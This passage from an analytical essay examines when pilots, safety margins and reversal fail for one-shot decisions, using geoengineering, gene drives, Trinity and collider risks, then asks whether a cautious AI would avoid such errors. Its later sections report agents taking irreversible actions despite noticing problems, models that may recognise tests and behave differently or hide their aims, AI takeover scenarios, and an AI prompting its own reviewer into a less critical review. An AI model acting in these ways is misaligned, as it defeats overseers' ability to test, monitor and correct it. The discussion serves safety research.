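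A second mentor helps only if the two are unlikely to miss the same problems. Both reviewers of the TGN1412 trial, for example, did not object to the short gaps between dosing one volunteer and the next. An agent that consulted two mentors who miss the same problems might become more confident but no safer.

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that people should use AI in high-stakes work only with a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without such a mentor it may be better not to use AI at all. But someone has to know how reliable the mentor is, and a good record on familiar problems is weak evidence of how the mentor will handle a new one. In the later paper they suggest that agents might also learn caution from bad experiences that fall short of catastrophe, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. This would help an agent only with dangers that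 cause milder harm first.

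## Where pilots, margins and reversal cannot be used

Pilots and reversal only work if a failure in the first stage would be survivable and would reveal the fault while there is still time to act on it. Six conditions can make that impossible. Other methods can be used under each condition, but they leave some of the risk in place.

### No small version gives the answer

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The best-known method would imitate large volcanic eruptions by spreading sulphur droplets in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three co-authors argued that nobody could test this method without deploying it at full scale.

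Engineers could fly a few aircraft and study the droplets that form behind them. But a lasting programme would release sulphur into air that already contained droplets, and theory predicts that those droplets would grow. Larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively, so the programme would need more sulphur than engineers would estimate from a test in clean air.

Natural variation in the weather would also hide the effect of a small release. When Mount Pinatubo put 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, the planet cooled by about 0.5°C the following year. Kasatochi in 2008 and Sarychev in 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and scientists could not distinguish any response from ordinary variation. Robock's group thought a useful test would have to be large and last about ten years. In simulations, 5 million tonnes a year cooled the planet but also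 reduced summer monsoon rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. Releasing the sulphur only over the Arctic did not confine the effects to that region, because the same monsoons weakened.

In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) disagreed. They used a climate model to study deployment below full scale, and concluded that such a deployment could provide a meaningful test of the climate's response within a decade. A test at half the strength has to run four times as long, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years.

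Whether ten years is enough depends on what the test is supposed to detect. Suppose global temperature varies by 0.1°C from year to year (one standard deviation), and researchers compare the average for the ten years before the test with the average for ten years during it. The random error in the difference is about 0.045°C, so they would easily detect a cooling of 0.25°C. Now suppose rainfall in one farming region varies by 10% from year to year and the test reduces it by 5%. The researchers would have only about a 20% chance of detecting the loss. To have an 80% chance, they would need about 63 years of data from before the test and another 63 from during it. The critics of small tests are therefore more convincing about local harm, which matters most to farmers, than about global temperature.

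A weaker test would limit how badly each person might be harmed, as a low first dose does in a drug trial, but it would still reach everyone on Earth at once. Some effects would also appear only at full scale, as the market equilibrium effects of a national jobs scheme do.

Reversal is also unreliable. In the simulations that Robock's group reviewed, ending a full programme made the climate warm much faster than if the programme had never started. The organisers would have to reduce the sulphur slowly, even if they suspected that it was causing a drought.

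Scientists can instead study volcanic eruptions and test their climate models against what followed. But Pinatubo's droplets fell out of the stratosphere within a year or two, before the climate had fully responded, so even a large eruption is a poor guide to the effects of a cloud that people maintain for decades.

### The smallest trial can spread

A *gene drive* is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria by reducing the number of mosquitoes or by making them unable to carry the parasite.

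Suppose a perfect drive does its carriers no harm and mosquitoes mate at random. An offspring passes on an ordinary copy of the gene only if it inherited ordinary copies from both parents. If a share *q* of gene copies carries the drive, the share of ordinary copies therefore falls from 1 − *q* to (1 − *q*)² in one generation. The table starts with the drive in one of every 1,000 gene copies.

| Generations after release | Share of gene copies with the drive | Share for an ordinary gene with no advantage |
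|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 23% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 64% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 98% | 0.1% |

Real drives are less efficient, and mosquitoes can become resistant to them, but the calculation shows why a small release does not keep exposure small. In a population of constant size, each mosquito has on average two offspring that survive to breed, and a perfect drive is passed on to both. If the number of survivors varies at random around two (a Poisson distribution), even a single escaped carrier has about an 80% chance of starting a line that keeps spreading. The chance would be lower in practice, since most mosquitoes leave no surviving offspring and a few leave many.

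The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases. GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* describes them. Researchers begin with small indoor cages. If the insects behave as intended, the researchers move to large outdoor cages or to places that would limit the insects' spread, such as an isolated site. The third phase is staged open releases, and the fourth is monitoring after a health service has adopted the mosquitoes.

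This sequence works well for insects that cannot establish themselves. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes a small release of sterile males in Burkina Faso by Target Malaria, a research alliance. It also describes trials in Brazil and the United States by the company Oxitec, which used fertile males whose effect on the local population should eventually disappear. As of 2021, nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild.

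Releasing a self-sustaining gene drive from a cage into the open air may be the last step anyone controls, because the later stages of the rollout can then happen without anyone's approval. WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* therefore recommends starting gene-drive tests under physical confinement. Cage tests can show whether the drive copies itself and how quickly resistance appears, but not what happens when the insects meet related species or when predators lose a source of food. A trial on an isolated island would reveal more, but a boat or strong wind could carry the mosquitoes to the mainland.

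Geneticists have also designed drives that should die out. In a *daisy-chain drive*, one piece of DNA helps a second to copy itself, and the second helps a third, which carries the useful trait. Nothing helps the first piece, so if it puts its carriers at even a slight disadvantage, natural selection gradually removes it. Without it, the second piece declines too, and then the third. Other designs spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, so a few escaped insects would not be enough to spread the drive.

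A trial of one of these drives can show how the useful trait affects mosquitoes and disease, but it is weak evidence of how far a self-sustaining drive would spread. Health services may prefer to use the limited version permanently, although they would then have to keep releasing mosquitoes. There is also a small chance that a DNA rearrangement would let the limited drive's pieces support one another indefinitely. Researchers could try to stop a runaway drive by releasing a second one to overwrite it, but releasing the second drive would also be an experiment in the wild.

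### The first test is already the dangerous event

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the neighbouring air as well, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. (Some writers think that building superhuman AI may be a similar case, in which the first full test is also the danger.)

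*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the scientists could not completely rule it out. They relied only on calculations when they exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test of July 1945.

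The best-known version of the argument is a secret report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, the year after the test. A reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. The report called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor" and found that it fell as the temperature rose but always stayed above 1. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces the report's abstract, which gives a safety factor of only about 1.6 just beyond 10 million electronvolts, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

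The factor of 1.6 is less alarming than it looks, because the bombs of the time could not heat the necessary volume of air to anywhere near that temperature, and the three scientists had deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that fast nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. They also identified another way for the air to lose energy, which would have increased the factor. But the factor allowed only for errors in the energy balance they had calculated. They acknowledged that some other kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and that their argument needed more work because it was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

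Some of that work could be done on a small scale. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. They replaced a guess in the calculation with a measured value, at no risk to anyone outside the laboratory, though they could not reproduce an explosion in the atmosphere. They came after the Trinity test but before most hydrogen bomb tests, some of which released about a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that no explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans.

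People often quote a probability of slightly less than three in a million that the Trinity test would ignite the atmosphere. Nautilus traces the figure to a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported it as the limit the physicist Arthur Compton had been willing to accept. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was impossible. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what the scientists calculated. Even if Bethe was right about the physics, the scientists knew less in July 1945 than he did when he wrote that. Three months after Trinity, Teller told a colleague that the risk had been greater at the time of the test because they had extrapolated further from known facts.

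Natural conditions can sometimes stand in for a test that cannot be run. In an essay republished online, Bethe (2020) compared the material around an atomic bomb with the inside of a star. The centre of an ordinary star is hotter, at about 20 million degrees, so nuclear reactions should be less frequent around a bomb than in stars.

Physicists used a similar argument when critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, converting ordinary matter into a form called *strange matter*, or triggering a collapse of empty space to a lower energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes their reply. Fast particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been hitting the Moon and stars for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can produce. The Moon and stars are still there, so such collisions are probably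 harmless.

But when a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever it creates flies away at high speed and has little chance to react with other matter. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the product may move slowly enough to stay in the Earth, so physicists had to extend the argument to cover slow products. For strange matter, one study considered clumps that cosmic rays might create in space. These would have slowed down and ended up inside new stars, where they would have caused visible explosions. The study put the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, below two in a billion per year.

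### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate like this assumes the argument behind it is sound. To find the actual probability of a catastrophe, one also has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

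Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The second term is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. That is a hundred times the reported risk, so nearly all the danger comes from the possible flaw. (Hansson's case for lifeboats on an "unsinkable" ship depends on the same reasoning.)

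| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion, from either of two independent arguments | 1 in 10,000 each | 1 in 1,000 if both are flawed | about 1 in a billion |
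| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |

A second, independent argument that a risk is low adds far more reassurance than a lower estimate from the same argument, which adds almost none. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be confident enough in an argument to take such a number as the actual risk.

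Ord and colleagues had some evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the leading journals do. The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would mean about a 0.3% chance of error in the whole argument.

In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if disasters that destroy planets were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.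 Their revised limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original figure.

That episode shows the weakest part of the formula, which is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Past mistakes give some idea of how often arguments are flawed, but hardly any evidence of that chance. In an example with illustrative numbers, Ord and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine at CERN near Geneva, when the world had 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought physicists needed to argue for such a low figure, though someone who finds the disaster scenarios far-fetched might accept it at once.

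Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They say there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to do so as dropping it. Their argument depends on judging which dangers have a plausible mechanism, but people already have to judge that when they decide which risks deserve a report.

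The formula is most useful for improving safety arguments. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that became trapped in the Earth without harming it. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail, like the layers of copper, clay and rock around nuclear waste. The three arguments share some physics, so they are less independent than the two in the table, but they are much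 better than a single argument.

### Waiting does harm

During an epidemic, people may die while researchers complete a careful, staged trial. Suppose that 1,000 people have caught a disease that kills 1% of patients. A new vaccine would stop the disease from spreading, but there is a 10% chance that it has a rare side effect that would kill 100 of the million people due to receive it. A three-week trial can therefore save at most 10 lives on average by revealing the side effect. The table shows the deaths that waiting would cause.

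| Time for total cases to double | Extra cases during three weeks | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7,000 | 70 |
| 2 weeks | about 1,800 | 18 |
| 3 weeks | 1,000 | 10 |
| 12 weeks | about 190 | 2 |

With these invented figures, the trial is worthwhile only if cases take more than three weeks to double. A realistic trial would be even less worthwhile, because researchers would have to vaccinate about 30,000 people to be reasonably sure of seeing a side effect this rare.

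Researchers can instead learn while they act. In Guinea in 2015, they tested an Ebola vaccine on groups made up of a new patient's contacts and those people's own contacts. They vaccinated some groups immediately and others after 21 days, choosing at random. According to the first published results, from the tenth day onwards there were no cases among the 4,123 people in the immediate groups and 16 among the 3,528 in the delayed groups. The researchers then stopped delaying the vaccine.

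The 16 cases show that waiting can harm people even in a short, well-designed trial. They were also the evidence that the vaccine worked, because if everyone had received it at once, researchers would have found it much harder to tell whether the vaccine or the epidemic's natural decline had protected people. The trial concentrated the vaccine on the people most likely to catch Ebola, so it could produce an answer quickly. But it could not rule out rare or slow side effects, which doctors had to watch for as more people received the vaccine.

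### Harm appears after the observation ends

The patients in the fialuridine trial fell ill in the thirteenth week. The harm from diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, took much longer to appear. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and some of the daughters exposed in the womb developed a rare cancer of the vagina or cervix, typically in their late teens or early twenties.

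In 1971, doctors in Boston compared eight young women who had vaginal cancer with 32 healthy women of similar age. The mothers of seven patients had taken the drug while pregnant with them, and none of the healthy women's mothers had. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed women would be patients was about one in two million. Eight patients were enough because this cancer, unlike the heart attacks on rofecoxib, hardly ever occurs in women so young who weren't exposed to the drug. Later that year, the FDA advised doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women.

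A longer trial would probably have missed the cancer. In a study published in 1953, about 840 women in Chicago took the drug during pregnancy, and they would have had about 400 daughters. The cancer affects roughly one exposed daughter in 1,000. Even if researchers had followed all the daughters for twenty years, they would have had about a two in three chance of seeing no cases.

But the Chicago study did find that the drug did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors who stopped prescribing it for that reason protected their patients' daughters from a cancer that nobody yet knew about. Demanding good evidence of benefit is therefore one of the few precautions that work in time when harm may take decades to appear. It helps less when the treatment works, because doctors then have a good reason to keep using it while the hidden harm builds up.

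Animal studies that cover more than one generation can also help, as can long-term records of who received a drug. Researchers can use the records to find and warn people later, but this does not undo the exposure.

### The other side adapts

A trial is a poor guide if an opponent learns from it too. In 1942, British scientists knew that strips of aluminium foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. The Royal Air Force waited more than a year to use the method, called Window, largely because it feared the Germans would copy it. German engineers had discovered the same effect and kept it secret for the same reason.

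When the air force first used Window, over Hamburg in July 1943, it lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. The Germans soon relied less on radar to guide individual fighters and more on searching for bombers by eye. In a raid on Berlin a month later, the air force lost 56 of 727 bombers, or 7.7%. Berlin was farther away and strongly defended, so the Germans' adaptation explains only part of the difference. But an officer who had treated Hamburg as a pilot test would have greatly underestimated losses in later raids.

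Investors adapt as well. The finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 patterns that academic papers claimed could predict share returns. Profits from trading on the patterns were 26% lower after the period each paper studied but before it was published, and 58% lower after publication. Lucky findings can account for the first drop. The larger fall after publication suggests that investors read the papers and reduced the profits by trading on the patterns.

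Armies can rehearse in secret, with some of their own people playing the enemy, to find obvious weaknesses without alerting the opponent. However, these stand-ins may share the planners' blind spots. Planners can also prepare several methods in case one stops working. A larger safety margin is less dependable against an intelligent opponent than against the weather, because the opponent will look for an attack the margin does not cover. Similarly, anything that can recognise a test and behave differently during it may pass every trial and still cause harm in use.

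| Condition | What fails, and why | Substitute | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No informative small version | Pilots, because the effect appears only at full scale or disappears in the noise | Natural events, models and a weaker dose over a longer time | Local harm that nobody can detect for decades |
| The smallest trial can spread | Phased trials and rollback, because exposure grows by itself | Cages, isolated sites and drives designed to die out | Escape, and effects that appear only in the wild |
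| The first test is the dangerous event | Trials and reversal, because nobody may survive a failure | Measuring the inputs, natural comparisons and several independent arguments | A flaw that the arguments share |
| Waiting does harm | Slow stages, because people suffer between them | Learning while acting, with a short comparison | Rare or slow side effects |
| Harm appears after observation ends | Trials of practical length, because the damage is not yet visible | Evidence of benefit, animal studies over generations and long-term records | Harm to everyone exposed before the discovery |
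| The other side adapts | Pilots and fixed margins, because opponents respond to them | Secret rehearsals and several methods in reserve | A response that nobody imagined |

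## Whether a cautious AI would avoid most one-shot errors

The six conditions put some decisions beyond the reach of pilots, margins and reversal, but many others remain. An AI that means well and plans far better than people do might get through nearly all of those safely. The case for expecting this rests on five premises:

1. The AI can break most serious one-shot problems into smaller or reversible steps.
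2. It can recognise the steps that nobody can reverse.
3. The AI, its users and their competitors will accept the cost and delay.
4. What the AI learns on a small scale still holds at the decisive step.
5. The risk left in each decision falls faster than the number of decisions grows.

The first four conditions have to hold for the same problem. If each held for 80% of serious problems, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41% of them, which is not a majority. The fifth condition concerns all the decisions together.

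### Breaking a decision into steps

Some one-shot decisions are dangerous only because of the order of the steps. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no suitable seat, the traveller has no flight. If it looks for the seat first and finds none, the traveller still has the original flight. A good planner could find many such reorderings, and most of what agents do today already seems reversible.

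But a single irreversible step can spoil a plan made almost entirely of reversible ones. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible mistake limits every later correction, so the harm includes everything that follows from it. A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that the founder of a failing company may be free to try again, but with less money and a worse reputation. A founder who has £1 million and spends £400,000 on each attempt gets two attempts, however many small decisions each one involves.

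Splitting a problem into smaller steps still helps when one decisive step remains, because the AI can settle everything else beforehand and has less to get wrong at the end. The first premise is therefore plausible for ordinary tasks such as travel and programming, but much weaker for decisions that affect everyone at once, such as solar geoengineering, where the smaller steps leave the main question unanswered.

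### Recognising the irreversible step

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents hold back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and right to refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the user wants a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law, but in the second task the official register lists the 2025 draft as the approved one. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that chose at random whether to act would score at most 25% on average.

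The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem only after taking the irreversible step, and then said that they could not go ahead. For example, an agent might cancel a flight and only then discover that the rebooking instructions contradict each other.

These results understate what a future AI could do. The tests date from May 2026 or earlier, and companies have released stronger models since. Each model had one attempt at each task. About half the tasks asked only for information, so they involved no irreversible action. An AI system generated the tasks, though three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94 well designed.

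An AI may also recognise that an action is unsafe and take it anyway, as *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes. Developers can rely less on the AI's judgement by running a separate, simpler check before an action takes effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tried this on 9,930 computer commands. The check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

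Suppose one command in 100 is invalid. Out of 10,000 commands, the check would catch 96 of the 100 invalid ones and flag 990 valid ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. One part of the check, which looks at the form of the command and the program it calls, caught half of all errors without any false alarms. But checks of this kind look for invalid commands, and a valid command can still delete the wrong file. The second premise holds only if the AI can spot commands that look sensible but do permanent damage.

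Choosing tools whose mistakes are obvious may help more. Althoubi also studied ways for an agent to edit a program. If the agent gave the line number of the text to replace and the file had shifted by one line, the edit silently corrupted 99.1% of files. If it quoted the text to replace, a mistaken edit failed visibly and left the file unchanged, so the agent didn't need to be good at noticing this kind of mistake.

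People are an imperfect standard for judging the AI, since Waghmare and Sufi had trouble classifying even familiar tools by whether their effects could be undone. The second premise is most believable when an effect clearly can or clearly cannot be undone, and least believable when that depends on what outsiders have already seen or done.

### Accepting the cost and delay

A cautious AI needs to ask for approval only rarely if it can tell which actions are irreversible. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible and it asks only before those, it asks about eight questions in 1,000 actions. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other actions, it asks about 107. Its user may then start approving requests without reading them, so if the second premise fails, it can cause the third to fail too.

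Anthropic's data on customers' agents show that people tend to supervise harder work less. They appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. Less supervision doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff intervened less often when using its programming agent, 3.3 times a session, down from 5.4, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But when an action is irreversible, someone still has to intervene before it happens.

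Competition is a harder problem than impatience. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes several of its wargames in a comment on *Irretrievability*. In them, AIs somewhat more capable than people told company chief executives that they could not reliably make the next generation of AI safe, and advised a pause or at least a slower pace. The chief executives overruled them for fear that rivals would get ahead. This is weak evidence about real executives, because players in a game risk nothing, but it shows how an AI could give good advice and still not prevent the error.

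Kokotajlo thinks a company might pause for a month but would not pause for a year. A longer delay would probably require several companies to agree. If each of five competitors were 90% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree is only 59%. A law that bound all five would remove much of the reason to refuse, because none of them would fall behind the others by waiting.

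### The "first critical try"

AI researchers have argued for years about the fourth premise as it applies to the *alignment* of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. Alignment is the problem of giving such an AI the goals its makers intend. A *critical try* is an attempt whose failure would be unacceptable, for example because the AI could then take control and prevent another attempt.

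This dispute matters even for an AI that means well, because people may ask it to build a more powerful successor. People also base their belief that it means well on watching it in situations where it could do only limited harm.

In *Irretrievability* (May 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that earlier learning helps but may not be enough. His main example is the Maginot Line. The French had learned a great deal from the First World War, and their new forts had air conditioning and underground railways to protect supplies. Yudkowsky thinks these forts would easily have held in the earlier war. But the French had never fought with the technology of 1940, and some of what their generals believed they had learned was wrong. They could see the invasion unfold battalion by battalion, but they could not rebuild the line before the next battalion arrived.

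Yudkowsky argues that AI developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then apply what they learn to systems strong enough to do so. A stronger system may detect this difference in its power and behave differently as a result. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion.

The Maginot Line shows that good preparation can fail, but one campaign cannot show how often it does. The invasion was also close to a one-shot decision for Germany, and the German plan worked. Yudkowsky mentions that the French ignored some war-game results suggesting the Germans might come through the Ardennes, so France did have useful small-scale evidence.

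Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* to a list of Yudkowsky's arguments from June 2022. Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often treats this as if it meant they can't learn anything about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. He expects developers to train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so their methods never have to handle one drastic jump in capability. He also thinks they can study in advance how an AI might hide its aims.

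But Christiano is not especially optimistic about what people will do with this knowledge. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures will not force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one less.

Sam Marks, also an AI researcher, wrote in a comment on Christiano's reply that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on non-critical tries. In a 2026 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he argued that each new level of AI capability carries some chance of an irreparable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. In his view, this process repeats a limited number of times, until either a catastrophe happens or an AI can handle later stages properly. He wrote that how much the work helps depends on how long people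 have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how similar those AIs are to the stronger ones.

Joe Carlsmith, who has written separately about critical tries, likewise stresses that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI that tries to seize power and fails. He adds that people sometimes get a complex project right on the first try, as with the Moon landing.

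Each side says the other misreads it. Yudkowsky says critics take "only one try" to mean that people should learn nothing from earlier AIs, or that a superintelligence would win instantly. One commenter collected statements by Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and a fourth researcher as examples of this misreading. Others objected that these researchers were answering the 2022 list or making points of their own, and that most of them clearly accepted that there would be a critical try. One commenter who reread the list judged that Christiano's "can't learn anything" mildly exaggerated it and that Marks had described it accurately.

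Yudkowsky's 2026 essay allows for learning, so pointing out that experiments are useful is not enough to rebut it. But the essay doesn't estimate how much people can learn, and Marks says this is why it did not change his mind. Suppose an unprepared attempt would fail 80% of the time. If experience with weaker AIs removed half of that risk, 40% would remain, and if it removed 95%, 4% would remain. The experience helps a great deal in both cases, but most people would call it enough only in the second. Neither side has evidence that establishes how much of the risk experience would remove.

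### How different the decisive step is

Kokotajlo suggests treating "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit was very different from anything before it. Launching a space capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely to the International Space Station is hardly a first try, although the passengers are new.

He expects the decisive AI to be well towards the rocket's end of the scale. Its design and training will probably differ from those of earlier models in several ways at once. Unlike a rocket, it may recognise a test and behave differently. Even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, it may change its mind when it meets new ideas and arguments in work that no test included.

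*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes that each generation of AI build and align a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Lessons from one generation should then transfer better to the next, but even a small increase in ability can take an AI past the point where an attempt to seize control would succeed. The proposal also replaces one large critical try with several smaller ones.

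Developers could also make the decisive step less new or less critical. Kokotajlo suggests very realistic tests, with measures to keep the AI from recognizing them as tests, and layers of monitoring to prevent one failure from becoming a catastrophe. Engineers and drug developers already use both practices in other forms. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on what people do beforehand, and so on how much delay they accept under the third premise.

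### How risk accumulates

A risk that looks small in one decision can become a near certainty over many. If each of 10,000 independent decisions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster in all of them is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If the risk per decision is 1 in a million, the chance of at least one disaster over the same 10,000 decisions is about 1%.

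Breaking problems into reversible steps reduces the number of decisions that cannot be undone. If only 0.8% of those 10,000 decisions are irreversible, 80 remain, and even if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance is about 8%. This is the strongest support for the fifth premise, although it relies on the first two.

AI will also make more decisions as people give it more work. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 irreversible decisions in its first year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, and the number of decisions doubles every year.

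| Yearly change in risk per decision | Chance of a disaster within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost certain | almost certain |
| Falls by a quarter | 68% | almost certain |
| Halves | 10% | 26% |
| Falls by three quarters | 2% | 2% |

When the risk per decision only halves, the improvement just cancels the growth in decisions, so each year adds another 1% to the total risk. The total levels off only in the last row. The fifth premise is also slightly too weak, because the risk per decision has to fall much faster than the number of decisions grows. If the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by only 1% of itself each year, the chance of a disaster would still approach 63% in the long run.

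The same arithmetic applies to critical tries. Kokotajlo guesses that people would have about a two in three chance of getting through one if there were no other difficulties, such as pressure from competitors. At those odds, the chance of failing at least one of two independent tries is 56%. He admits that he has no good way to calculate the overall risk. Marks's point that the number of rounds is limited partly answers this concern, because the series of dangerous decisions ends if an early generation of AI learns how to make every later one safe.

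### Copies that make the same mistake

These calculations treat the decisions as independent, but copies of one AI model share its training and may share its errors. Suppose 10,000 copies face the same decision and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it wrong.

| | Copies err independently | Copies always err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | almost 100% | 0.1% |
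| Chance that all 10,000 fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

Shared errors make a failure-free outcome far more likely than independent errors do, but they leave a small chance that everything fails at once. If people can repair ten separate failures but not 10,000 simultaneous ones, independent errors are safer, even though some failure is almost certain.

Staged use helps more when copies of an AI share the same errors, because the first copy to fail shows what would happen to the others. But if the copies all act on the same day, or the harm takes months to appear, the warning comes too late to use.

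Shared errors also make it less effective to have one copy check another. A reviewer that catches 90% of mistakes would cut a 1 in 1,000 risk to 1 in 10,000. But if the reviewer misses half of the mistakes because it would make them itself, and catches 90% of the rest, it removes only 45% of the risk. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that a separate instance of the same AI is a useful reviewer on fairly simple work but has systematic limitations. For example, when an AI starts the reviewer itself, it sometimes gives instructions that lead to a much less critical review. A different model, a person or a physical test may catch more of the mistakes that matter, even if it is a worse reviewer on average.

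### Most errors and most harm

An AI could avoid most one-shot errors yet prevent very little harm. Suppose that without its help people would make 100 errors, of which 95 would cause 1 unit of harm each and five would cause 1,000 each, for a total of 5,095. If the AI prevented all 95 small errors, 5,000 units, or 98% of the harm, would remain. If it prevented one large error and no small ones, 80% would remain.

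Pilots and staged rollouts are best at finding faults that are common, quick to appear and confined to one place, and those faults usually do limited damage. An AI that followed current practices more diligently than people do would therefore still catch mainly small errors, unless it put extra effort into the few largest decisions.

Anthropic's figure that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible counts those actions but doesn't measure how much harm they could do. Anthropic warns that one error among the rare high-risk actions can still be significant. Similarly, an AI's score on a set of test tasks normally counts every task equally, so a model can improve its score without getting better at the cases where a mistake would do the most damage.

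### What greater capability adds

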